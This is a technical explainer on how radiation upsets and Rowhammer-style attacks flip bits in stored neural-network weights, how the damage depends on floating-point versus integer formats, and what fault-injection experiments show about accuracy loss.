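# Bit flips in neural network weights: radiation upsets, deliberate attacks, and protection by voting and ensembles

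## How stored weights come to be altered

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called parameters. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by running the network on many examples and adjusting them until the outputs are good enough. After that, they usually stay fixed. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. The rest are mainly biases, which the network adds to the result. The last layer of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, has about 4.1 million weights and 1,000 biases, according to *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2019).

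A computer stores each weight as a short row of bits, commonly 32, 16 or 8. If one bit flips from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, the weight becomes a different number. This may cause no visible failure. An ordinary program may hang or crash because a flip can send it down the wrong branch. A neural network does the same multiplications and additions whatever its weights are, so it keeps running and may return a worse answer, as Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*.

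Radiation is the usual natural cause of bit flips in stored weights. Flips from radiation are routine in orbit but rare on the ground. An attacker can also flip bits on purpose.

### Where the weights sit, and why a flip stays

A weight usually passes through several memories before the processor calculates with it. The trained network is stored in flash, which holds bits as trapped electric charge and keeps them when the power is off. When the program starts, the computer copies the weights into DRAM, its main memory, where each bit is the charge on a tiny capacitor. For this step, large AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked in layers beside the processor. The processor then loads the weights, a portion at a time, into SRAM, the fast memory on its own chip, where each bit is the state of a small loop of transistors. A small network may fit entirely in SRAM.

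How long a flip lasts depends on which copy of the weights it hits. In an SRAM buffer, it lasts until the processor overwrites it with the next batch of weights. In DRAM, it lasts until something reloads the network from flash, which may not happen until a reboot weeks later. A flip in flash survives the reboot too. DRAM refreshes its cells many times a second because their capacitors leak, but this doesn't correct a flip. The refresh circuit reads each cell's current value and writes the same value back.

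Engineers call these errors soft because writing the correct value over the wrong one removes them. *Open-source IP cores for space* (Di Mascio, Menicucci and colleagues, 2021), a survey of radiation errors in processors, defines the term this way. Most programs change their working data all the time, which erases many flips before they matter. But inference (running a trained network on new inputs) normally only reads the weights, so one flip in main memory enters every later calculation that uses the weight. Flips can also be frequent. A data recorder on the OrbView-2 mission had more than 200 a day (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Learning in Space*).

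The two standard remedies for bit flips are error-correcting code (ECC) and scrubbing. ECC adds extra bits to each word of memory so that the hardware can detect and repair a limited number of flips in that word. Scrubbing regularly rewrites memory with corrected data so that flips do not accumulate.

### What a particle does to a memory cell

In orbit, the particles come from the Sun, from outside the solar system (galactic cosmic rays), and from the Van Allen belts, where the Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles. The atmosphere stops most of these particles before they reach the ground. According to Yan and colleagues, chips on the ground are exposed mainly to neutrons that cosmic rays produce, plus alpha particles from the chips' own packaging. Manufacturers can reduce the alpha particles by choosing cleaner packaging, but neutrons are difficult to shield against because they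 pass through most materials.

A charged particle crossing silicon knocks electrons loose, leaving a trail of free electrons and "holes", the positively charged gaps where the electrons were. A neutron has no charge and does this indirectly, by striking an atomic nucleus and throwing off fragments that ionize the silicon. Far from any transistor, the electrons and holes mostly recombine without effect. Close to one, the electric field and diffusion carry some of the charge to the transistor's drain, one of its terminals, causing a brief pulse of current. The sensitive spots are the drains of transistors that are switched off at that moment, according to training slides from TRAD, a radiation-testing company.

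An SRAM cell stores a bit in a pair of inverters, each holding the other in place. The pulse pulls the voltage on one side the wrong way, while a transistor on that side pulls it back. If the voltage recovers before the disturbance gets round the loop, the bit survives. Otherwise, the second inverter switches and the feedback locks in the opposite value. Course slides from the European Space Agency, ESA (2017), plot this process for one cell and three strikes. They give each strike's linear energy transfer, which is the energy the particle loses per unit of distance, divided by the density of the material. The cell recovered from a strike of 40.5 MeV·cm²/mg and flipped at 45. Its threshold was about 42.

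A DRAM cell has no such loop. The stray charge changes the voltage on the cell's capacitor, and if the change is large enough, the next refresh reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength.

Newer chips run at lower voltages, so it takes less charge to flip a cell. Below the 130 nm generation (generations are named by nominal feature size, and smaller is newer), even a proton can flip a cell directly, although protons ionize only weakly. Pellish, Xapsos and colleagues, in *Impact of Spacecraft Shielding on Direct Ionization Soft Error Rates*, call this a serious concern for space missions, since protons are the most abundant particles in space.

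Smaller cells are also less likely to be struck by a particle, which tends to lower the error rate per bit. Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, a design for a satellite AI chip, argue that each bit has become less vulnerable and that total errors rise only because chips hold so many more bits. The ground-level figures that Di Mascio and colleagues collect only partly fit this. The rate per bit stayed flat or fell slightly from 65 nm to 28 nm, but then rose to roughly ten times the 65 nm value at 14 nm.

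### Several flips from one particle

The charge from one strike can spread to neighbouring cells and flip several of them. This is a multi-bit upset. (Some engineers keep that name for flips within one ECC-protected word and call the general case a multiple-cell upset.)

Multi-bit upsets seem to have gone from rare to common as memory cells shrank. In the measurements that Di Mascio and colleagues cite, 95% of events in a 90 nm SRAM flipped a single bit. In a 65 nm SRAM only 45% did, and 27% flipped four bits or more. For a 32 nm SRAM they give 24% single flips, but this figure comes from simulated heavy ions and they consider it pessimistic. These figures are not directly comparable, because the particles and the chip designs differ. Wang and colleagues, who built an emulator of radiation errors from neutron tests on a 28 nm chip, assume far fewer multi-bit upsets, with at most 12% double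 flips, 2% triple flips and 1% anything larger.

Neighbouring memory cells may hold bits of different weights, because designers often interleave bits so that adjacent cells belong to different words. Wang and colleagues describe a flight record in which one particle changed two bytes from 5A to 5B (in hexadecimal) at addresses 512 bytes apart, flipping only the lowest bit of each. Spreading the flips across words helps error-correcting codes (ECC), since the common ones can repair only one flip per word.

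### Flips outside the weight memory

Radiation also hits the circuits that do the arithmetic. The resulting pulse, called a single-event transient, matters only if a storage element samples it when the clock ticks. Di Mascio and colleagues quote estimates that this happens for about 17% of strikes in 45 nm logic and 29% in 16 nm logic. In a neural network, a transient typically corrupts one calculation and doesn't affect the next input. Control circuitry is an exception. Tedeschi and colleagues note that one fault in a scheduler can affect many processing units at once or freeze the accelerator until someone resets it.

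Bit flips are worse in FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user defines by loading a configuration memory. Many satellites carry one. A flip in that memory changes the circuit itself. It can misroute a wire or change what a multiplier computes, and the fault lasts until the configuration is reloaded. Di Mascio and colleagues therefore liken these upsets to permanent hardware faults and leave them out of their model of soft errors. Flips in most configuration bits are harmless, however. In the tests they cite, about 3 to 6% of the bits were sensitive, after adjusting for how much of the chip the design filled.

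### Flips without radiation

Rowhammer is an electrical weakness of DRAM, which stores bits as charge in rows of cells. Reading any cell activates its whole row, and each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. Normally the memory's periodic refresh restores that charge in time. But a program that activates the same rows many thousands of times between two refreshes can drain or add enough charge to flip a bit in a neighboring row, and the next refresh then preserves the error. The program can do this without permission to write to the memory it damages, as long as it runs on the same machine and has its data in the right rows. Rowhammer therefore interests attackers who want to tamper with a network's weights, and they can try to choose which bit to flip, whereas cosmic rays flip bits at random.

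### How often radiation flips a bit

The upset rate is the expected number of flips per bit per day. Tedeschi and colleagues give rates of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in low Earth orbit, 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ in geostationary orbit (some 36,000 km up, outside much of the Earth's magnetic protection), and up to 10⁻² during an extreme solar event. These figures do not describe a single chip in three situations.

The geostationary figure comes from a 2017 paper by Malherbe and colleagues, who predicted the rate for a commercial 28 nm SRAM in the quiet phase of the solar cycle. Di Mascio and colleagues estimated the low-orbit figure for the same SRAM from the same data. Both figures are therefore estimates rather than counts of flips in space. The 10⁻² figure, which Di Mascio and colleagues take from Pellish and colleagues, is for a different memory during the worst five minutes in geostationary orbit. For the 28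 nm SRAM, the rate is only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ even in the worst week.

Other commercial chips measured in flight had much higher upset rates than the low-orbit estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A 65 nm SRAM averaged 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in low Earth orbit, 300 times the estimate. Memory chips on the JASON-2 satellite averaged about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ over three years, nearly 1,000 times the estimate. Part of the gap is due to orbit, since JASON-2 flew at 1,336 km, where the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region in which the radiation belt dips towards the Earth, is wider than at lower altitudes. Differences between the chips probably explain much of the rest. The estimate is a reasonable baseline for a fairly tough modern SRAM, but optimistic for whatever memory a cheap satellite carries.

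A worked example gives the scale. Take a network with ten million weights of 8 bits each, which makes 8 × 10⁷ bits. The expected number of flips is the number of bits times the upset rate times the number of days:

8 × 10⁷ × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.04 flips per day, or 1.2 flips in 30 days.

If flips arrive independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where m is the expected number. That gives about 4% for a day and 70% for the 30 days. A language model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits, and at the same rate it would suffer about 56 flips a day. (A model that size would sit in DRAM, so applying an SRAM rate to it is only a rough guide.)

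| Memory and setting | Upsets per bit per day | Flips per day in ten million 8-bit weights | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level, assumed value | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.002 | Di Mascio and colleagues |
| 28 nm SRAM, low Earth orbit, estimate | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 | Di Mascio and colleagues |
| 28 nm SRAM, geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.37 | Di Mascio and colleagues |
| 65 nm SRAM, low Earth orbit, measured | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 | Di Mascio and colleagues |
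| JASON-2 memory chips, measured | 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ | 38 | Wang and colleagues |
| 28 nm SRAM, geostationary orbit, worst week | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 | Di Mascio and colleagues |
| Another SRAM, geostationary orbit, worst five minutes | 10⁻² | 800,000 (about 2,800 in the five minutes) | Di Mascio and colleagues |

These estimates assume that flips are independent, that there is no ECC or scrubbing, and that there is no shielding beyond what the published rate already includes. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, because some upsets flip several bits at once and upsets cluster by location. On the FORMOSAT-3 satellites, every reboot that upsets caused happened in the South Atlantic Anomaly or over the poles, in bursts that a daily average hides.

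Shielding prevents some radiation upsets but not others. For a 45 nm SRAM, Pellish and colleagues calculated that thickening an aluminium shell from 0.1 mm to 2.5 mm would cut upsets from trapped protons by a factor of about 10,000. It would not reduce upsets from galactic cosmic rays, which would still occur at a rate of 8.64 × 10⁻⁷ per bit per day however thick the shell was.

Bit flips are rare at ground level but do occur, and one published estimate of their frequency is too low. Yan and colleagues start from a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ that a given SRAM bit flips in a nanosecond, or about 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁰ per day. They put the chance of at least one flip in a month at up to 10% for a typical network with more than ten million parameters. But ten million 32-bit weights contain 3.2 × 10⁸ bits, and 30 days contain 2.6 × 10¹⁵ nanoseconds, so at their rate the expected number of flips is about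 1.1 and the chance of at least one is about 67%. A figure of 10% would fit a network of one million parameters. At the lower sea-level rate in the table, the expected number for ten million parameters is about 0.26 flips a month, which gives a 23% chance of at least one.

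## What one flipped bit does to a weight

Flipping one bit can change a weight by less than a ten-millionth of its value, or it can turn 0.05 into a number with 38 digits. The effect depends on the number format and the bit's position. Most networks store weights as floating-point numbers or small integers, and bit flips affect the two differently.

### Floating-point weights

Floating point is scientific notation in binary. In the 32-bit version, the usual format for training, a number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

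(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

Here the exponent is a whole number from 0 to 255 and the fraction lies between 0 and 1. The formula holds for "normal" numbers, whose exponent is between 1 and 254. The format reserves exponent 0 for zero and some extremely small values, and 255 for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity). Yan and colleagues omit the 2 from the formula, but this must be a mistake, because the errors they give for each kind of flip match the version above.

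The weight 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. Its sign bit is 0, its stored exponent is 122, or 01111010 in binary, and its fraction is 0.6. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.05. The top exponent bit counts for 128, so flipping it raises the stored exponent from 122 to 250 and the weight to 1.6 × 2¹²³, about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

Two 16-bit formats use half the memory of 32-bit floating point. Standard 16-bit floating point has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and its formula subtracts 15 from the stored exponent instead of 127. The stored exponent of 0.05 is 10, and flipping its top bit makes it 26, which turns the weight into about 3,277. Bfloat16, a common format for language models, keeps all eight exponent bits and has seven fraction bits. It is essentially the first half of a 32-bit number, so a flip in its top exponent bit does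 as much damage as in the 32-bit format.

| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | 0.05 after rounding | Sign flipped | Top exponent bit flipped | Top fraction bit flipped | Lowest fraction bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 8 and 23 | 0.0500000007 | −0.05 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 0.034 | 0.0499999970 |
| 16-bit float | 5 and 10 | 0.04999 | −0.05 | 3,276 | 0.034 | 0.05002 |
| bfloat16 | 8 and 7 | 0.05005 | −0.05 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 0.034 | 0.0498 |

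Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *RangeGuard*. A flip in the fraction changes a weight by at most half its size, and a sign flip changes it by twice its size. A flip in the exponent bit worth 2ⁿ multiplies or divides the weight by 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The factor is 2 for the lowest exponent bit, 4 for the next, then 16, 256 and so on up to 2¹²⁸.

The loss of accuracy follows the same order. Yan and colleagues looked for the worst single flip of each kind in ResNet56, an image classifier. The worst flip of a top exponent bit lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, to the level of random guessing. The worst sign flip was in the first layer and lowered accuracy by 28 points, while sign flips in other layers did far less damage. The worst flip of a top fraction bit lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

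Ko and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, flipping bits in one position of the bfloat16 format at a time. Sign and fraction errors had little effect until the bit error rate reached 10⁻⁵, but exponent errors caused some runs to collapse at a rate of 10⁻¹². The test covered 156 billion activations (the signals passing between layers) and only about one billion weights, so nearly all the flips hit activations. The results are therefore good evidence about which bits matter, but weaker evidence about how often a flipped weight ruins a language model.

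### Why almost every trained weight is exposed

A top exponent bit does this damage only when it flips from 0 to 1. Unfortunately, it is 0 in almost every trained weight. The bit adds 128 to the stored exponent, so it is 1 only in weights with a magnitude of at least 2, and trained weights are mostly much smaller. In *UniCASE*, Hassan and Rehman (2026) found weights clustered around zero in three image classifiers, and *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) reports a network in which the top exponent bit was never 1.

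The exponent of a weight with magnitude from about 0.00003 to just under 2 begins 0111. Flipping the leading 0 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and is the only flip in the 32-bit word that can make the weight enormous. Flipping one of the three 1s divides it by at least 65,536, which practically deletes the connection. Flipping any of the last four exponent bits can make the weight larger or smaller but leaves its magnitude below 2. For 0.05, those four flips give about 0.0002, 0.8, 0.0125 and 0.1.

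Fault injection supports this. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped the exponent bits of an AlexNet image classifier one at a time and found about 1.19 million flips that reduced its accuracy by more than a tenth, all of which changed a 0 to a 1. In two small networks examined in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), 91 to 93% of the flips that did this much harm were in the top exponent bit.

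There are a few exceptions. A weight with a magnitude of at least 1 but less than 2 has exponent 127, which the flip changes to the reserved value 255. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and the others become NaN. A NaN is also harmful, because any sum that includes it is NaN. A weight of 2 or more already has a 1 in the top position, so the flip shrinks it to nearly zero. A weight of exactly zero, common in networks with pruned connections, becomes 2.

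Standard 16-bit floating point has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its top exponent bit is also 0 for magnitudes below 2, but flipping it multiplies the weight by 65,536 rather than 2¹²⁸.

### The bounded damage of integer formats

An 8-bit quantized network stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale factor. Some schemes first subtract an integer called the zero-point, which is 0 in this example. With a scale of 0.002, the weight 0.05 becomes the integer 25, or 00011001. In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit of 25 therefore subtracts 128, which gives −103 rather than −25, and the weight becomes −0.206.

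| Bit flipped | 7 (top) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | −103 | 89 | 57 | 9 | 17 | 29 | 27 | 24 |
| Weight | −0.206 | 0.178 | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.048 |

Flipping bit j changes the integer by 2ʲ, whatever the weight was. The average change over the eight bits is (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128) / 8 = 255 / 8, or about 32 steps, and the maximum is 128 steps, half the range. With this scale factor, a flipped weight stays between −0.256 and 0.254.

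The damage to an 8-bit weight is bounded but can still be large. A flip that moves this weight by 32 steps changes it by 0.064, which is more than the weight itself. In a 32-bit weight, 23 bits are fraction bits, and most of those hardly matter. A typical flip therefore does more damage in the 8-bit format, although the worst flip does far less.

Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, flipped every bit of every weight in a tiny network that steers a small robot. Single flips changed 6.2% of outputs in the 32-bit version, 10.2% in bfloat16 and 2.6% in the 8-bit version. But about 73% of the changes in the 8-bit version exceeded 5% of the output value, against about 9% in the 32-bit one. Multiplying these figures shows that about 1.9% of flips cause errors that large with 8 bits, and 0.6% with 32. The 8-bit network has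 a quarter as many bits to hit, so the overall risk is about the same. The network's neurons use the hyperbolic tangent, which never exceeds 1, and this probably protected the 32-bit version when flips made its weights very large. Many larger networks use ReLU, which passes on any positive signal at full size.

In a harsher test on image classifiers, integer formats did much better than floating-point formats. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) loaded weights into a 4 MB SRAM chip, hit it with one electromagnetic pulse, and ran the networks with the corrupted weights. The pulse corrupted 6 to 7.5% of the bits. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights became NaN, and accuracy fell to nearly chance in both floating-point formats. An 8-bit VGG-11 stayed at about 70% accuracy, roughly the same as before the pulse.

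However, this test probably makes integer weights look more resistant to faults than they are. The pulse overwrote many bytes with the hexadecimal values FE and FF. Breier and colleagues treat these as the largest possible weights, but in two's complement they mean −2 and −1, which are close to zero. Random flips would have scattered the weights more widely.

### Scale factors and biases

The scale factors in a quantized network are often 32-bit floating-point numbers, each shared by a whole layer or by one channel or block within it. If the top exponent bit of a scale factor flips, 0.002 becomes about 6.8 × 10³⁵. The stored 25 then stands for 1.7 × 10³⁷, as in the 32-bit case, and every other weight that shares the scale factor is multiplied by the same amount.

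Random flips rarely hit a scale factor. In a layer of 10,000 8-bit weights that share one 32-bit scale factor and one 8-bit zero-point, the two shared numbers take up 40 of 80,040 bits, or about one in 2,000. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks this kind of quantization between pure integers and floating point for resilience.

Biases are also vulnerable, because they are 32-bit integers even when the weights and inputs are 8-bit. The processor sums the products of weights and inputs in a 32-bit total to avoid overflow, and adds the bias directly to that total. One step of the bias equals the weight scale times the input scale. If these scales are 0.002 and 0.02, a flip in the top bit changes the bias by 2³¹ × 0.00004, or about 86,000.

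*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes the effect in a network that assigns each pixel of an image to one of six classes. The last layer has one integer bias per class, and the largest has a magnitude of about 26,000. Flipping the top bit of a bias changes it by more than two billion, so the network assigns either every pixel or no pixels to that class. The predicted error rate ranges from 16% to 100%, depending on the class.

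*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared random bit flips in the high-precision parameters and 8-bit weights of ResNet18. One flip in a high-precision parameter, such as a bias, lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while the median loss from one flip in an 8-bit weight was zero. The 8-bit weights made up as much as 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image networks tested, so quantization protects well against random upsets but much less against an attacker who can target the remaining bits. Quantized language models have the same weakness because they often keep normalization weights, which rescale the signals between layers, in floating point.

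### Networks without numerical weights

Some networks avoid the problem by having no numerical weights. In a lookup-based network, each neuron is a small table of stored bits. Its inputs, each 0 or 1, form an address, and the neuron outputs the bit at that address. A table with two inputs has four entries and can reproduce any two-input logic gate, so networks of logic gates are a special case of lookup-based networks. The network counts the 1s that the last layer outputs for each class and picks the class with the most.

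In a neuron stored as a lookup table, a flipped entry matters only when the inputs select it. With six binary inputs, that is one input pattern in 64, and the neuron's output is then wrong by one bit. A flipped weight in an ordinary neuron affects the result whenever the corresponding input isn't zero.

Bacellar and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation on four small tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting faulty machines by sound. They flipped each parameter bit independently with a fixed probability and repeated this about 100 times per setting. The conventional networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons, in formats from 32-bit floating point to one bit per weight.

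Floating-point networks fell to chance accuracy at a bit error rate of around 10⁻⁵, while one-bit networks stayed usable up to about 10⁻³. At 10⁻³, the 32-bit and 16-bit networks had lost about 62 points of accuracy on average, and the lookup networks had lost almost none. The tests at higher rates compared lookup networks with standard convolutional networks, and the floating-point versions of these were at chance by an error rate of 1%. The lookup networks lost 2 points with 10% of their bits flipped and 8 points with 20%, and reached chance only at 50%.

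Size explains part of the gap. The 32-bit digit network is 795 KiB, or about 6.5 million bits. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, 65 bits flip, and about two of them are top exponent bits, which is consistent with the network collapsing at that rate. The lookup network for the same task is only 6 KiB, so it would have half a flip on average. But size can't explain why the lookup network still works at a rate of 10%, with nearly 5,000 wrong bits, so its structure must be robust.

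These error rates are high for radiation. At the low-orbit estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day, an unprotected memory would take about 55 years to reach an error rate of 10⁻⁵. At the rate measured on the JASON-2 satellite, it would take three weeks to reach 10⁻⁵ and nearly six years to reach 10⁻³. Lookup networks could therefore be useful in some unprotected satellite hardware, but only for small tasks so far. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown these networks can replace large convolutional networks or transformers, the architecture behind language models.

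## How much accuracy random upsets cost

Most random bit flips do not measurably reduce a neural network's accuracy, but a few destroy almost all of it. Researchers find out how often each happens by fault injection, which means deliberately flipping bits in simulation or hardware and measuring what changes. The results depend mainly on the number format and how many weights the network has.

### How a fault-injection experiment works

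The experimenter starts with a fault model, which defines what stored numbers can be corrupted, how many bits flip in each trial and how long a flip lasts. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes a fault injector for language models that can flip bits in a weight just before the model uses it, or in an activation just after the model computes it.

A program then flips bits at random, runs the network on a test set and compares the answers with those of the intact network. It restores the original weights and repeats the trial with new random bits, often 50 to 1,000 times. The comparison is valid only if the intact network gives the same answers every time. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so Huang and colleagues make theirs always pick the most likely word.

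Simulated injection is quick and needs no special hardware, but most simulations flip bits independently. Bacellar and colleagues warn that correlated faults, such as the failure of a whole line of memory cells, can do more damage than these simulations predict.

One common measure, the accuracy drop, is the clean accuracy minus the faulty accuracy, in percentage points. Another, the relative accuracy drop, divides that difference by the clean accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25%. Hong and colleagues used the relative drop when they counted flips that lowered AlexNet's accuracy by more than a tenth.

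Silent data corruption is a wrong output without a crash or an error message. Experimenters usually report it as the share of trials in which the output differs from the intact network's. Outputs can change without lowering accuracy. If a flip makes a classifier wrong about one image it used to get right, and right about another it used to get wrong, two outputs have changed but the accuracy is the same.

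### What an average hides

Suppose that in 100 trials, 95 networks stay at 80% accuracy and five drop to zero. The mean is 76%, although no single network has that accuracy. The mean is the right measure for an operator with hundreds of satellites who cares about the total number of usable images. For a single satellite that steers by its network, the operator needs to know the spread and the worst case, because the five failures matter far more.

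In experiments, random bit flips often leave most runs reasonably accurate while accuracy in some collapses towards zero. Ko and colleagues found this pattern at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁸ when they tested ResNet-50, an image classifier, in the bfloat16 format. They ran 100 trials at each error rate.

Rare failures also take many trials to find. If each trial fails with probability f, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 5% when f ≈ 3/n. Fifty trials without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 6%, and a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3%.

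### Single flips in two image networks

Lange and colleagues tested a network designed to find clouds in a satellite's images so that the satellite doesn't waste bandwidth sending cloudy ones. The network is a U-Net, a type that labels every pixel. They trained three copies from different random starting weights, and on 50 test images the intact copies averaged 91.1% accuracy.

They then flipped one bit at a time and ran the 50 images again. They did this 50 times for each of the 44 layers and for each part of the floating-point number: sign, exponent and fraction. With three copies, that makes 3 × 44 × 3 × 50 = 19,800 flips.

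Most flips had a negligible effect, and some flips in fraction bits even raised accuracy. Exponent flips in the layers nearest the input and output did the most harm. Sign flips mattered only in the first layers, and much less than exponent flips. Lange and colleagues plot these harmful exceptions but don't quantify them. As a rough guide to how bad they can be, the worst exponent flip that Yan and colleagues reported for ResNet56 lowered accuracy by about 70 points.

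Radiation would probably produce an even larger share of harmless flips. A third of the flips in this experiment hit exponents, which make up only a quarter of the bits in a 32-bit number. Each layer also received the same number of flips, which over-represents the small outer layers of the U-Net because particles hit large layers more often. However, 50 repeats is a small sample for rare failures. If the exponent bits were equally likely to flip, only about six of the 50 exponent flips in each layer of each copy would have hit the top bit.

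*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* reports a much larger experiment. It also uses a U-Net, but this one divides road scenes into classes such as road, vegetation and sky. The researchers compared four versions of the network. Pruning, which removes the least useful parts of a network, cut the number of parameters by 99%, and quantization cut the size by another three quarters. Neither greatly reduced the overlap between predicted and correct areas, measured as a share of the total area the two cover together.

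| Version | Parameters | Size | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 31.14 million | 118.77 MB | 94.67% |
| 32-bit float, pruned | 0.31 million | 1.24 MB | 94.48% |
| 8-bit integer | 31.14 million | 29.70 MB | 94.44% |
| 8-bit integer, pruned | 0.31 million | 0.31 MB | 94.39% |

The main campaign made 155,000 single flips, 1,550 in each group of parameters, and checked the effect of each on ten images. In the floating-point versions, it flipped only the top 12 bits because a first round showed that lower bits rarely mattered. The error was the share of pixels that changed class, which is a stricter test than accuracy.

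The number 1,550 comes from a standard sampling formula. For a margin of error of 2.5 points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025² ≈ 1,537 trials. But the results are also split across 12 bit positions, which leaves about 129 flips per position in each group and raises the margin to nearly 9 points.

In the floating-point versions, flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the damage. When that bit flipped in one of the last layer's six biases, 34% of pixels changed class on average, close to the 37% the researchers had predicted from the class frequencies. In the 8-bit versions, flips in weights outside the first layer had almost no effect, and the 32-bit biases were the most vulnerable parameters.

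A flip was more likely to do harm in the pruned networks, because pruning had removed many of the weights that could be corrupted harmlessly. However, a pruned network has a hundredth of the bits, so in orbit it receives a hundredth of the flips. It suffers more than the unpruned network only if each flip does more than a hundred times as much damage.

### How accuracy falls as flips accumulate

The same researchers also flipped between 1 and 2,000 random bits at once in the 8-bit versions, with 150 repeats for each number of flips. The full-size network lost little accuracy, and the pruned one lost more. But the test was much harsher for the pruned network, because 2,000 flips is a bit error rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁴ in that network and about 8 × 10⁻⁶ in the full-size one.

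Their conversion to time is wrong by a factor of about a million. They assume 20 FIT (failures per billion hours) per megabit and calculate that the full-size network would take 8.3 days to accumulate 1,000 upsets. The network takes up about 240 megabits, so at that rate it would have one upset every 24 years and reach 1,000 in about 24,000 years. By coincidence, eight days is about right for the memory chips on the JASON-2 satellite, which had a far higher upset rate.

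In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) found the same general pattern in two 8-bit image classifiers. Accuracy fell as they added flips, then levelled off at 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. Their fault rate is the number of flips divided by the number of vulnerable bits in one pass through the network. Those bits include temporary values such as activations and running totals, so the rate is not comparable with the bit error rate of stored weights.

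Much of the early work on this question was motivated by saving power rather than by radiation. Lowering a memory chip's voltage reduces its power use but makes some of its bits unreliable, and the Minerva project at Harvard (2016) studied how many of these errors a network could tolerate. A follow-up, Ares (2018), found that the tolerable error rate varied by orders of magnitude between networks, and recent results vary just as widely.

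| Network and format | Bits flipped | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one-bit weights | Parameters | Usable up to about 10⁻³ | Bacellar and colleagues |
| One hidden layer, 32-bit float | Parameters | Collapse at about 10⁻⁵ | Bacellar and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, bfloat16 | Weights and activations | No change up to 10⁻⁹, most runs near zero by 10⁻⁷ | Ko and colleagues |
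| Llama-3.2-1B, bfloat16 | Weights and activations | Some runs collapse at 10⁻¹⁰, most by 10⁻⁹ | Ko and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bfloat16 | Weights and activations | Loss visible at 10⁻¹⁰, all runs at chance by 10⁻⁹ | Ko and colleagues |

Size explains much of the difference in the error rates at which floating-point networks begin to fail. A network with N weights has N top exponent bits. At a bit error rate of p, about N × p of them flip, so one flip is expected when p is around 1/N. This rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a one-hidden-layer digit classifier with about 200,000 weights, 4 × 10⁻⁸ for ResNet-50 with about 25 million, and 10⁻⁹ for a language model with a billion. Each figure is within about a factor of ten of the rate at which that network began to fail.

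The rule is approximate, partly because Ko and colleagues also flipped activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, a rate of 10⁻⁹ produces about 2,500 flips, about 16 of them in weights.

The rule may also explain a result that Bacellar and colleagues attribute to how errors add up in wide layers. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40 points of accuracy, while one with 64 lost very little. The wide network has about 813,000 weights and would average eight flipped top exponent bits, compared with 0.5 for the narrow one, which has about 51,000 weights.

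Integer weights don't have this cliff, because no single flip can move one by more than half its range. For a neuron with inputs x and B-bit integer weights w, Bacellar and colleagues derive the expected squared error of its weighted sum:

p(1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × Σx² + p² × (Σx(1 + 2w))²

The first part is random scatter, and the second is a systematic shift that depends on p² and is usually small when flips are rare. With 8 bits, (4ᴮ − 1)/3 is 21,845, so the scatter is equivalent to adding random noise of about 148 × √p steps to every weight.

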